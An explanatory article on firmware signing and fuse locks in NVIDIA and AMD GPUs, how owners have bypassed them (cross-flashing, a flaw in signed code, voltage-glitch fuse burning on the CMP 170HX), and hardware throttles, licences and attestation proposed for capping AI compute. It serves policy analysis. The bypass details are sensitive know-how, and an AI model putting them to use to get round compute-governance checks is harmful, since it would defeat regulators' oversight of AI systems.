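For a while, Nouveau used the GSP by default only on the RTX 40 series, and owners of RTX 20 and 30 cards had to turn it on. In June 2025 a contributor proposed making it the default on those older cards too, because it was better tested there and much faster than the old method. Skeggs, who had maintained Nouveau for years at Red Hat and by then worked for NVIDIA, had no objection in *Set DRM_NOUVEAU_GSP_DEFAULT to default y* (2025), and a patch followed in July.

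| Cards | Signed firmware required? | Clocks under Nouveau |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 600 and 700 series | No | Users can raise them by hand on many cards |
| GTX 900 series (most cards) | Yes | Near boot speed |
| GTX 10 series, Titan V | Yes | Near boot speed |
| RTX 20 and 30 series | Yes | Full range through the GSP, optional at first |
| RTX 40 series | Yes | Full range through the GSP, by default |

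This made the cards faster under Nouveau but did not give its developers control of the clocks. The driver leaves clock management to the GSP, which runs NVIDIA's signed firmware. Nouveau's status page lists fan control on these cards as working but notes that the firmware manages it. Any limits NVIDIA puts in that firmware also apply under the open driver.

### The cards in between

The GTX 900 and 10 series and the Volta generation have signed firmware but no usable GSP, so this route does not help them. NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver also excludes the older GPUs, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia transitioning to open source GPU kernel modules for Linux* reports. In April 2025, *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* (Ekstrand, 2025) announced that a modern open-source graphics driver worked on these cards, but described most of them as "stuck forever at boot clocks". Those cards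 could run recent games in principle, but at boot clocks they were barely fast enough to draw the desktop.

A new open-source Linux driver, nvdriver, may change this. *Nachgebauter Nvidia-Treiber umgeht GPU-Sperren, steigert Performance* (WinFuture, 2026) reports that it appeared in late November 2026 and that its developers used AI to reverse-engineer NVIDIA's software. They want it to cover every generation from Maxwell to Rubin, but Volta is the only one they have tested on real hardware so far. *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a 26% gain in memory bandwidth on the Tesla V100, a Volta data-centre card. If the gain is confirmed, memory-bound decode on that card could speed up by as much as a quarter.

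WinFuture calls the restrictions that nvdriver targets artificial software locks. If that is right, the project removes limits that NVIDIA had left in its driver, where no signature check in the chip protects them. Signed firmware held Nouveau back, but so did a shortage of people willing to do slow, unpaid reverse engineering. AI has made that work much easier, but it does not help anyone compute a signature without the key.

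### AMD's checks and its adjustable power tables

AMD had signed some of its GPU firmware for longer than NVIDIA. PC Perspective pointed out in 2015 that AMD had always given open-source developers signed files that they could not modify. This did not severely limit AMD's open driver, because the files provided all the firmware functions it needed. Nouveau's trouble came more from the missing power-management firmware than from signing itself.

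In 2016, AMD's Windows driver checked for edited BIOS images. With the Vega generation in 2017, AMD built a security processor into its GPUs, so the chip itself checks firmware before other units, such as the SMU, run it.

It is less clear how well this protects the tables in the VBIOS. In *Request replies from only bold charismatic AMD VBIOS enthusiasts with advice only*, a thread on TechPowerUp's forum, the owner of an RX 5600 XT described changing only the temperature limits in the card's VBIOS. The card has a switch that selects one of two images. With the switch in the overclocking position, AMD's flashing tool stopped with a signature mismatch. In the silent position, it wrote the edited image, although the fan settings then disappeared from AMD's software. The error came from a program on the owner's computer, so it doesn't show what the chip would have done with the image, and one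 card is weak evidence either way.

An owner who only wants to change the power limit may not need to modify the VBIOS. AMD's driver passes a table of power, clock and voltage settings to the SMU, and on many cards an administrator can substitute another table in software. The owner who raised the power limit of the MI25, a Vega card, did this. MorePowerTool, a Windows program that the RX 5600 XT owner considered too limited, also stores a replacement table where the driver will find it.

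In these cases AMD's signatures stayed intact. The SMU ran genuine firmware, but that firmware took its limits from an unsigned table. NVIDIA's protected region is meant to prevent this kind of substitution, at least for the data inside it. To judge a power limit, an inspector would need to know every source from which the firmware accepts limits, and a valid firmware signature doesn't provide that information.

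### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the maker's secret key signed exactly these bytes, assuming the key has not leaked and nobody has broken the signature scheme.

A signed image can pass the signature check on a board it wasn't made for. Suppose a maker sells two cards with the same chip, one limited to 450 W and the other to 600 W, and signs both images with the same key. The 600 W image is genuine, so it also passes the signature check on the 450 W card. To reject it, the chip would need a second check that compares the image with an identity stored in the board or in fuses. Cross-flashing depends on that check being weak or absent.

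A signature does not expire by itself. If a new law led the maker to release firmware with a lower power limit, every older image would still carry a valid signature, and an owner could go back to one. A cap delivered by update would therefore depend on the usual defence, a minimum firmware version number in the chip's fuses that an update can raise but nobody can lower.

Signed code can also contain mistakes. A mistake in heavy-secure code is especially serious, because an attacker who takes control of that code gains its access to nearly the whole chip, while every signature check still passes. The Falcon flaw of 2026 made this a practical concern. The maker can sign a corrected version, but that helps only if the chip stops accepting the old one. The boot ROM is trusted because it can't be changed, so no update can correct a mistake there.

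## How have limits been bypassed since firmware was signed?

There is no sign that anyone has forged an NVIDIA firmware signature, but owners have bypassed limits on cards that require one. Some flashed genuine firmware made for a board with a higher power limit. In 2026, researchers exploited a mistake in NVIDIA-signed code on a mining card, the CMP 170HX, and later burned new settings into the chip's fuses. NVIDIA had cut the card's speed on one common instruction to about 1/32 of normal, but a fully unlocked card now beats an A100 in one benchmark.

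### Genuine firmware on the wrong board

In late 2025, owners of RTX 5090 cards from several makers flashed them with a VBIOS that Asus had made for its ROG Matrix model. It carried a valid signature, so other makers' cards ran it too. The VBIOS allows 800 W, about a third more than the ordinary RTX 5090 limit of around 600 W.

The extra power could not increase speed much. Under the cube law, a third more power supports a clock about 10% higher, and the real gain was probably smaller, as it had been for the GTX 680 owners. Decode would benefit even less.

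Cross-flashing can also overheat the cable. The standard power connector on an RTX 5090 is rated for 600 W, and the ROG Matrix can draw power beyond that through a second connector that most other cards lack.

A borrowed image can also make the card's power readings wrong. With one image that had a 1,000 W limit, software reported a draw of over 1,300 W while a meter showed about 700 W. This could be explained if the image was calibrated for shunts with about half the resistance of those on the board, which would nearly double every reading. If the firmware enforced the limit using those readings, it would cap the true draw at about 540 W, below the factory limit. But the reported draw went well past 1,000 W, so the firmware was apparently not enforcing the limit against the number it reported.

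Some overclockers alter the power-sensing circuit so that it reads low. If it registers only two-thirds of the true power, a 600 W cap allows 900 W.

### The flashing tools of 2023

NVIDIA's flashing tool compares the board identity in a firmware image with the card's and stops if they differ. In August 2023, hobbyists released two tools, OMGVflash and NVflashk, that could write the image despite a mismatch. TechPowerUp and other sites reported that the tools had broken NVIDIA's signature lock. That would have let owners edit their limits freely again, as they could on Kepler cards.

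NVflashk's developer doubted that claim, and users posted logs in which the signature check had failed. The logs are consistent with the tools having only skipped a comparison that ran on the owner's computer. Skipping it was enough to put a genuine image on a different board, but it did not change what the GPU would run.

The confusion is understandable because the GPU checks a new image only when it next starts, and a flashing tool can report success before then. A recent card running with a power limit that no manufacturer had ever shipped would have been convincing evidence of a bypass.

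Two years later, RTX 5090 owners flashed an 800 W image from Asus, which is further evidence that the lock held. They would not have needed that image if they could have raised the limit to 800 W in the one they already had. Cross-flashing can raise a card's limit only to the highest value that any maker has had signed for a compatible card.

### The limit that NVIDIA removed by accident

In February 2021, NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, to discourage miners from buying cards meant for gamers. NVIDIA said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. The following month, it released a beta driver containing internal development code that disabled the limiter in some configurations, so miners using the driver did not need to break a signature. NVIDIA withdrew the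 driver, but miners had already saved copies.

### A mining card made from an A100 chip

NVIDIA announced that limiter together with the Cryptocurrency Mining Processors, a line of cards for miners. The most powerful was the CMP 170HX. *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500* (Tyson, 2021) describes it as a 250 W card with 4,480 arithmetic cores and 8 GB of memory. NVIDIA also made a 10 GB version.

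The mining card in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) uses the GA100, the same chip as the A100. According to Kate, the GA100 has 128 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) and appears in almost 20 products. NVIDIA burns fuses to make different products from identical chips, partly to switch off defective circuits and partly to sell cheaper versions. A retail A100 has 108 active SMs, while the mining card has 70, calculated at 64 cores per SM.

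NVIDIA also slowed the circuits that it left on. The main target was the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c in one step. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of such steps, so the instruction dominates AI work. In one step it performs two operations, so 4,480 cores at 1,410 MHz should reach

4,480 × 2 × 1.41 billion ≈ 12.6 TFLOPS

on 32-bit numbers. The CMP 170HX managed 0.39 TFLOPS, or about 1/32 of that. The card could also use only a fraction of the memory in its package. Its PCIe link, the connection to the rest of the computer, carried only about 1 GB/s, and NVIDIA disabled NVLink, a faster connection between GPUs.

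Mining needed none of these things, but it did need memory bandwidth, which NVIDIA left at up to 1,500 GB/s. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a talk at a German hacker conference, reports that ordinary 16-bit arithmetic also kept its full speed of about 50 TFLOPS. These two exceptions made the card good at decode from the start, for models that fit in 8 or 10 GB.

Owners recovered much of the missing 32-bit speed without changing the firmware. They changed their programs to multiply and add in separate steps, which NVIDIA had not slowed. Each step performs one operation instead of two, so the programs could reach at most about 6.3 TFLOPS, which is half of 12.6 and 16 times the restricted rate. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) measured a gain of more than 15 times, close to this limit. Language models gained less, though at some levels of precision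 they ran more than three times as fast.

NVIDIA's restriction had worked as designed throughout. It simply applied to an instruction, and there was another way to do the same sum.

### The flaw in NVIDIA's signed code

In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, a paper about a flaw in the GA100's security processor. A program signed by NVIDIA had a memory-handling bug that let the host computer take over the program's privileges and change settings reserved for trusted firmware (King of Computer Media, *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked*, 2026).

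The program passed the signature check, correctly, because it was exactly what NVIDIA had signed. Pry did not need NVIDIA's secret key and did not open the card.

The unlock raised 32-bit throughput by a factor of about 31, according to King of Computer Media. That would be roughly 12 TFLOPS, which matches the full rate for 4,480 cores. The article also gives a figure of 94 TFLOPS, but that is impossible for this many cores at 1,410 MHz. The tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices and do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, became about 15 times faster. Krohn puts the unlocked card at 200 TFLOPS. An A100's tensor cores can do 312 TFLOPS on dense 16-bit matrices with 108 SMs, which scales to 202 TFLOPS for this card's 70 SMs, so the card now performed like an A100 with about a third of its SMs missing.

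Faster tensor cores would help prefill and training most, but the extra memory mattered more for decode. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* that by August a free program, CMP Unlocker, had turned 8 GB cards into 64 GB cards and 10 GB cards into 40 GB cards. A memory shortage had made large-memory GPUs very expensive, which gave hobbyists a strong reason to try unlocking these cards.

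Memory capacity can greatly affect speed. At four bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights occupies 35 GB. The factory card could hold at most 8 GB of that, so the other 27 GB would have to cross the 1 GB/s link for every token, which takes 27 seconds. In practice, an owner would let the computer's main processor handle that part or choose a smaller model. With 64 GB available, all the weights fit on the card, which could read them about 43 times per second at 1,500 GB/s. This raises the ceiling from one token every 27 seconds to about 43 tokens per second, with no change to the memory clock.

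The sources disagree about where NVIDIA stored the restrictions. King of Computer Media reports that NVIDIA described them as permanently locked by fuses. Krohn ran the mining card's VBIOS on an early A100 sample and concluded that the limits on computation and memory came from the firmware, not from a permanent defect or fuse. Tom's Hardware also attributes them to firmware.

Both can be partly right. Software restored the arithmetic speed and most of the memory, so even if a fuse recorded those limits, privileged code could override it. But software did not restore the disabled SMs or the last 16 GB on the 8 GB cards, because those restrictions depended on the fuses.

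### What the software could not unlock

Pry's method left several restrictions in place. The PCIe link ran faster than before but stayed below third-generation speed, while the A100's link is fourth-generation. NVIDIA had also left some of the link's components off the circuit board, which software cannot fix. Some memory settings, including built-in error correction, stayed locked. According to King of Computer Media, the paper says that Pry had found no way around these limits, but does not claim that they are unbreakable.

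The slow link matters most to people who split a large model across several cards. In *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user posted benchmarks from eight rented cards with 64 GB of fast memory each, or 512 GB in total. Each card still communicated with the host at about 1 GB/s. The user hoped that a faster link would later let the cards share the work on each layer of a model, which requires constant communication.

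Not every card had good memory to recover. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* says that NVIDIA built these cards from chips that fell short of the A100 standard, and suggests that 32 or 40 GB may be realistic for many of them. Popular AI's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (2026) says that some 10 GB cards could be made to report 80 GB, but programs hung or produced errors when they used more than about 40 GB. Kate's description of the hardware would explain this, since it puts only about 40 GB in the 10 GB model's package, compared with about 80 GB in the 8 GB model's.

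King of Computer Media reports that the unlocked settings survive a reset or a new driver because they are stored in a part of the chip that stays powered. Popular AI calls the software unlock reversible. Presumably the settings disappear when the board loses power, and the owner then has to reapply them.

### Changing the fuses

On 10 November 2026, Kate published a method for bypassing most of the remaining restrictions. It deliberately causes an electrical fault while the chip starts up, and lets an owner burn additional fuses in the GA100. The extra circuit costs $8–10, according to *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026).

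Because burning a fuse is irreversible, fuses can protect a limit permanently, but only if burning one always makes the chip more restricted. A feature that is disabled by burning a fuse stays off, since nobody can unburn it. But if the chip treats a burned fuse as permission to use a feature, anyone who gains the ability to burn fuses can permanently enable that feature. Kate found that several of NVIDIA's fuse settings work in this second way, and argues that a secure design would allow changes only towards more restriction.

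Kate's modified cards have 120–126 working SMs, depending on how many defects each chip has. NVIDIA enables only 108 on retail A100s so that chips with a few defects can still qualify. Nine of the ten 8 GB cards that Kate examined had 80 GB of usable memory, and the tenth had 64 GB, no more than the software unlock provides. Two modified cards also communicated over NVLink. In Kate's published test, PCIe ran at third-generation speed, which Pry had not achieved in June.

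The table shows what each method recovered on the 8 GB card. The 32-bit figures for the separate steps, the software unlock and the A100 are calculated from core counts and clock speeds.

| Card | Active SMs | 32-bit multiply-add (TFLOPS) | Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOPS) | Usable memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 170HX as sold | 70 | 0.39 | About 50 | 8 GB |
| With separate multiply and add steps | 70 | About 6.3 | About 50 | 8 GB |
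| After the software unlock | 70 | About 12.6 | 50.1 | 64 GB |
| After the fuse change | 120–126 | 22.8 | 85.9 | 64–80 GB |
| Retail A100 | 108 | About 19.5 | 72.5 | 40 or 80 GB |

In the 16-bit test, Kate's card was 18% faster than the A100. Kate's card had 124 active SMs, 15% more than the A100's 108, which accounts for most of the lead. The A100 may also have run slightly below its top clock.

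Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the claim that the card is faster than an A100 rests on this single benchmark. The benchmark is also a poor guide to AI throughput because it leaves out the tensor cores. Decode speed depends on memory bandwidth, and the two cards look about equal in that respect. Kate measured a read bandwidth of 1,883 GB/s on the CMP 170HX, and NVIDIA advertises 1,935 GB/s for the 80 GB PCIe A100. The CMP 170HX's additional SMs should speed up prefill until the card reaches its power limit. If that limit is still the original 250 W, an A100 in a server that allows 400 W could well be faster.

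Other owners have repeated the result. Popular AI describes a hobbyist who reached 80 GB and 126 SMs after nearly 15 hours of work, with help from AI coding tools. Some owners failed while changing the fuses, and Leong warns that a mistake can permanently ruin the card.

NVIDIA had seen this kind of attack before. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes how researchers used an electrical fault to take full control of the start-up process on the Tegra X2, an NVIDIA chip for small devices. The researchers already knew that its predecessor, the X1, was vulnerable. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and told them that future chip generations would contain protections. The GA100 had come out in 2020, so its design was already finished.

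### Prices, NVIDIA's response and other chips

The price of a used CMP 170HX rose after each unlock. Before the news spread, cards sold for roughly $100–200 according to Digital Citizen, or $400–500 according to King of Computer Media. By August 2026, some listings had reached $1,200–2,000. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* put the mining card at $2,500 and an A100 at $20,000. Even at that price, eight mining cards cost as much as one A100, with no guarantee that any would unlock fully. Chinese media warned about sellers who used the news to charge more for cards that could not be unlocked.

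Kate told NVIDIA's product security team about the fuse flaw before publishing it. Another researcher had found the same flaw independently, and Kate decided that the public should know. NVIDIA does not appear to have commented publicly.

NVIDIA has limited options for the cards already sold. It can correct the signed program that Pry exploited and ship the new version with its driver, but owners can keep the old driver unless NVIDIA makes the chips reject the old program. A driver update can't repair the electrical fault, which acts on the chip. The original author of the unlocking software, Amogh Munikote, stopped work in late November, but other people continued from copies of the code.

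Both unlocks have been shown on the GA100, but it is unclear which other GPUs they would work on. The A100 uses the same chip and may share the fuse flaw, but its owner has much less to gain, because at most 20 of its SMs are disabled and enabling them all would add 19% to its peak arithmetic rate. Other GPUs from the same period start up in a similar way and could contain the mistake that Pry found.

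The H100 and Blackwell chips use the newer Foundation Security Processor and no longer run the older sequence of start-up programs, so the same exploit should not work on them directly. King of Computer Media still treats Pry's paper as a warning for them. Both offer confidential computing, which is meant to hide a customer's model and data even from the server's operator. This protection relies on privileged firmware being free of such mistakes. The paper recommends that makers supply a security analysis covering this type of flaw when customers assess shared GPUs. It does not report a working attack on either generation.

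## Could these controls enforce a legal cap on AI computation?

In their present form, power limits and clock locks could not enforce a legal cap. An owner can lift most of them with one command, and several barely slow the work that a law would probably target. Researchers have proposed stronger controls that would slow or stop a chip unless a regulator has approved its use. So far these are mostly designs on paper or in simulators.

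A legal cap would have to meet four needs:

- It slows the work that the law covers.
- Its effect is predictable enough to write into a rule.
- It holds against an owner who has the machine, the passwords and a reason to want more speed.
- An outsider can check it without relying on the owner's word.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has a similar list and adds privacy, because a check should not expose a company's trade secrets or let a government watch its citizens.

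The law would also have to specify whether it limits each chip or a whole AI system. Aguirre's proposed limit, equal to about 100,000 H100s, applies to a system. If every chip ran at half speed, the owner could connect twice as many and reach the same total. A speed limit on chips therefore needs a limit on how many can work together. *Keep the Future Human* includes both a "speed limit" on a model's inference and a list in each chip's hardware of the other chips it may connect to.

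### How the existing controls compare

| Control | Slows the regulated work? | Predictable? | Resists the owner? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power limit | Only jobs that draw enough power | No. The loss depends on the workload, the chip and the data | Only at the VBIOS maximum | Roughly, with a separate meter |
| SM clock lock | Prefill, most training and large-batch decode | Yes for peak arithmetic, no for tokens | No. An administrator can remove it | With a surprise speed test |
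| Memory clock lock | Most decode | Fairly, but many boards have only one or two settings | No. An administrator can remove it | With a surprise speed test |
| Thermal limit | Only if the cooling is weak | No | No. The owner can improve the cooling | Hardly, because the effect changes with the room |

An SM clock ceiling is the best of these controls for enforcing a legal cap on arithmetic. A GPU maker could move the ceiling from the driver to signed firmware, where an administrator could not remove it. But a cap on what AI systems produce, such as tokens per second, would need something else.

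### Halving an H200's decode rate

Suppose a law requires owners to halve the rate at which each H200 generates text. A regulator might try a 280 W power cap, which is 40% of the default. In tests by Ma and colleagues, that cap reduced throughput by between almost nothing and 44%, depending on the batch size and output length, so it fell short of the required 50% in every test. A lower cap would not solve the problem, because a GPU working on one short request drew only 150–215 W.

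A power cap can at least reach the target on the RTX PRO 6000. Luo and colleagues measured 48 tokens per second at 400 W and about 15 at 300 W, so a cap between them would produce 24. If throughput fell linearly between those points, a 5% sensor error would move the result by about 5 tokens per second in either direction. The 300 W cap also raised the server's energy per token to 2.5 times its value at 400 W, so this rule would waste a lot of electricity.

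Locking the H200's SM clock at 780 MHz, 39% of its maximum, is no better at enforcing a cap. Decode, which writes the answer, lost about 1% of its speed with short outputs, or 4% in the worst case. Prefill, which reads the prompt, would lose about half its speed, since its large matrix multiplications slow down with the clock and normally ran at 1.5–1.6 GHz under Erlangen's 600 W limit.

For some models, no available SM clock would halve decode throughput. One of the five models lost no more than 5% of its decode throughput at 390 MHz, even with 32 simultaneous requests and 1,000 output tokens each. Throughput can't fall by a larger percentage than the clock does, so at the chip's slowest setting, 345 MHz, that model would still decode at 0.95 × 345/390, or 84%, of its full speed or more. Prefill would lose more than three quarters of its speed at that setting.

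A memory clock limit comes closer. If reading memory is all that holds decode back, half the memory clock means half the speed.

In the Erlangen tests, idle gaps between small programs also limited throughput. When Ma and colleagues slowed the cores, the extra running time had to fill those gaps before it could reduce throughput. A slower memory clock would probably have had the same effect, so even halving it might have made little difference on that setup. Slowing the memory should reduce throughput much more on a commercial service whose software has already closed the gaps.

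The owner could also double the batch from 32 requests to 64. Decode reads the weights once per step for the whole batch, so this would recover most of the lost tokens per second on short outputs, though each user would still wait twice as long. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the bytes per token and restore the original speed for everyone, perhaps with slightly lower quality. A rule would have to define "decode rate" as either the speed of each answer or the chip's total output, and specify which number formats it assumes.

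Slower memory would also affect work that the law does not cover. Many scientific programs are memory-bound and would slow down about as much as decode. Prefill on long prompts would slow down less, because it does enough arithmetic per byte to stay compute-bound at half the bandwidth.

### Throttles built into the chip

Ma and Forzani, the Princeton engineers who simulated clock cuts on an A100, want a chip that runs at full speed until someone has reason to distrust the AI on it, and then slows down by a chosen amount. They object that export controls limit a chip permanently, while a remote kill switch stops everything on it, including harmless work. A throttle with several levels allows a milder response when nobody is sure whether an AI system is dangerous.

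In their simulations, cutting either the on-chip network clock or the memory clock to an eighth of its normal speed slowed both prefill and decode, by 59–87%. Because these cuts were not selective, they kept clocks as a coarse backup and designed four throttles for the cache and for shared memory, a small, fast memory inside each SM. The table gives the losses at the deepest setting, which was an eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay. Flip-flops are circuits that store one bit each.

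| Throttle | What it does | Prefill speed lost | Decode speed lost | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Lets new data into only part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache delay | Holds each request for extra clock cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache response rate | Spaces out the cache's replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access | Lets fewer memory banks reply at once | 63% | 17% | None |

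These circuits are tiny next to the billions of transistors on a GPU, and they adapt techniques that chip designers already use. The three prefill throttles also took effect quickly. Prefill settled at its new speed within 5,000–7,000 clock cycles for two of them and about 80,000 for the cache-size throttle. At 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles take 57 microseconds. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which looks like a slip in the units.)

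Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, drawn from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The cache throttles slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language-model work. The shared-memory throttle was nearly as selective, except on one physics program that relies on shared memory. Switching off SMs, the most obvious way to slow a GPU, slowed almost everything.

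This separation would let a regulator set prefill and decode speeds independently. The losses were also similar for matrix multiplications from three different language models, which makes them more predictable than the losses from any power cap.

An owner with enough memory could weaken the effect of the cache delay by merging decode requests into very large batches. The delay works on small batches, but its effect shrank as Ma and Forzani increased the amount of work in each multiplication. Somewhere between 512 and 1,024 rows, the prefill throttles became more effective, so the regulator would have to switch on a second throttle to limit very large batches. The delay also has much less effect on attention, the step in which a model looks back at earlier tokens. That hardly mattered with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, but attention takes a larger share of the time in long conversations,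 so the delay would probably slow those less.

The design depends on the assumptions that nobody can change the chip's circuits and that no software can reach the throttle's controls. Ma and Forzani make these assumptions even for an AI system with broad access to the host computer and a human attacker who can touch the hardware. Some part of the chip still has to set the throttle's level. NVIDIA's restrictions on the CMP 170HX were settings of this kind, and owners changed them through a flaw in signed code and later through the fuses.

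If a throttle waits for a signal, the owner can also block the signal. Ma and Forzani propose a cryptographically signed trigger from a trusted authority. The signature prevents anyone from forging the command but does not ensure that it arrives. A standing legal cap would be safer if GPUs ran at the slow speed by default and needed permission to go faster.

### Licences to compute

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes putting a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date and it had a current operating licence where the rules required one. RAND, another think tank, published a similar scheme. According to CNAS, today's AI chips already have some of the necessary parts, but their makers do not usually design them to withstand a well-funded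 attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close this gap.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, concluded that the quickest version might need only a firmware update. A licence would be a small signed file specifying the chip it is for, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip would check the regulator's signature, record the licence number to prevent reuse, and count down the cycles. At zero it would stop and wait for another licence. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and about a year to deployment. The firmware would probably be simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 mining limiter, because it would not have to recognise what kind of work the chip was doing.

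Such a licence limits the amount of computation, and it is hard to turn into a speed limit. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which an H200 at 1,980 MHz would use up in just under six days. A regulator could aim for half speed by issuing one licence every 11.7 days, but the owner could still run the chip at full speed for about six days and leave it idle for the next six. This would limit the chip's average speed but not its peak speed.

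A "half-speed" rule that counted SM clock cycles would barely slow an owner running decode. The owner could lock the clock at 780 MHz, lose about 1% of decode throughput on short outputs, and use only about 79% of each licence before the next one arrived, so the chip would never have to pause. Petrie chose to count clock cycles for a different purpose, switching unauthorised chips off altogether, and it suits that well.

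Other units would fit a speed limit better. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licences for a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip would shut down or run "only at a reduced capacity". Counting memory transfers would track decode far more closely than counting cycles. Throttles like the Princeton ones could also provide the reduced capacity, so that a chip without a licence would slow down instead of shutting down. But to limit operations or transfers per second, the chip would also need a clock that the owner can't tamper with.

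That requirement appears in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It proposes a secure processor next to the AI chip that checks each program against rules that governments can update. If the processor detects tampering, it permanently disables the chip, for example with a tiny incendiary charge. The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Progress has been slower, according to *can hardware save us from software*, a later post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes about $4 million in funding and a successful demonstration of an early prototype, both in November 2024. It also says that no flexHEG projects were active when it was written and that there was little commercial reason for anyone to adopt the idea.

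Firmware is quick to deploy, but one mistake can defeat it on every chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building the check into the circuitry thousands of times. Each "security block" would control a small but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and stop it when the block's allowance ran out. The allowance would start at zero whenever the chip powered on. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

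An attacker who wanted to use such a chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the arithmetic circuits next to them. An electrical fault like the one used on the CMP 170HX would be much less useful, because it would have to succeed against thousands of separate circuits that run their checks at random times. Copying the same block 10,000 times does not protect against a mistake in the block's design, since every copy would contain it, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs with different cryptography. All of this requires new chips and would not affect the H200s already in use.

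US lawmakers have so far focused more on where chips are than on how fast they run. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify the location of exported chips. It was still going through Congress in April, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the draft excludes consumer hardware and prohibits features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. A mandatory throttle would probably need a different law.

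### Rollback protection and remote attestation

A cap delivered by firmware update would need two further features. Rollback protection uses the chip's minimum version number to reject older signed firmware that has no cap. Remote attestation lets the regulator confirm from a distance that the owner has installed the update. Combined with licences, they would work like this:

1. The maker releases firmware that contains the cap. The owner installs it, and the chip raises its minimum version number.
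2. The regulator sends the chip a random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old reply.
3. The chip replies with that number, its firmware version and its minimum version, and signs the message with a secret key unique to that chip.
4. The regulator checks the signature against the maker's list of public keys. If the versions are right, it issues the next licence.

An owner who refused the update would run out of licences. The same licensing system would force owners to install security fixes, whereas NVIDIA can't force fixes onto the mining cards it has already sold. Petrie points out that without forced updates, attackers could keep using a single flawed release indefinitely on any chip that still accepts it.

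Some of this exists already. NVIDIA's product brief for a version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists firmware authentication, rollback protection and the ability to revoke keys. Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to CNAS. Less is known about how much spare room AI chips have for recording used licences. Petrie guesses that the fuses have tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence used one bit and lasted a week, 100 bits would run out in less than two years, so the licences would have to last longer or the chip would need approval each time it started.

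Attestation only covers what the signed message contains. Checking the firmware version would not detect an overclocked memory chip, an altered power sensor or an unsigned table of limits like the one that raised the MI25's power. To enforce a speed cap, the message would have to include the limits in force, and the chip would need its own reliable measurements of clock speed and work done. RAND's researchers suggested comparing several measurements, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. Petrie adds that a mismatch should carry a penalty, such as loss of the rest of the owner's current licence.

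The message also comes from the chip being checked. Anyone who takes over the firmware that writes the message, or extracts the secret key, can falsify it. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, which considers how well a chip's protected areas could support an international treaty, names hardware auditability as the biggest problem. A government cannot easily confirm that a foreign company built a chip as its documents describe, and a hidden back door could make every signed message untrustworthy.

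### Would owners break it anyway?

In a blog post, Rohlf (2024) compares the CNAS and RAND proposals to digital rights management, the technology supposed to stop people from copying films and games. Rohlf argues that a governance mechanism would have to be nearly perfect because the people it restrains have possession of it. If every chip contains the same software flaw, one discovery compromises all of them. Restricting some chips also doesn't help if the owner can buy equally powerful unrestricted ones.

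The history of gaming and mining cards supports much of this. Owners patched AMD's driver in about a day, and a bug in one signed program let them unlock the CMP 170HX. These owners didn't have the money or staff of an AI company, and they usually gained little. A company with 100,000 chips capped at half speed would gain the equivalent of 100,000 more capped chips by removing the cap.

But hobbyists worked at home, where nobody inspected their cards and the worst penalty was usually a dead GPU or a void warranty. By contrast, O'Gara and colleagues count only a handful of companies that train the most capable models, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more and typically using over 100,000 H100s for a large system. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A regulator could realistically keep a register of these chips and visit the buildings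 that house them. Even the Chip Security Act, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes it, allows periodic on-site audits as one way to verify where chips are.

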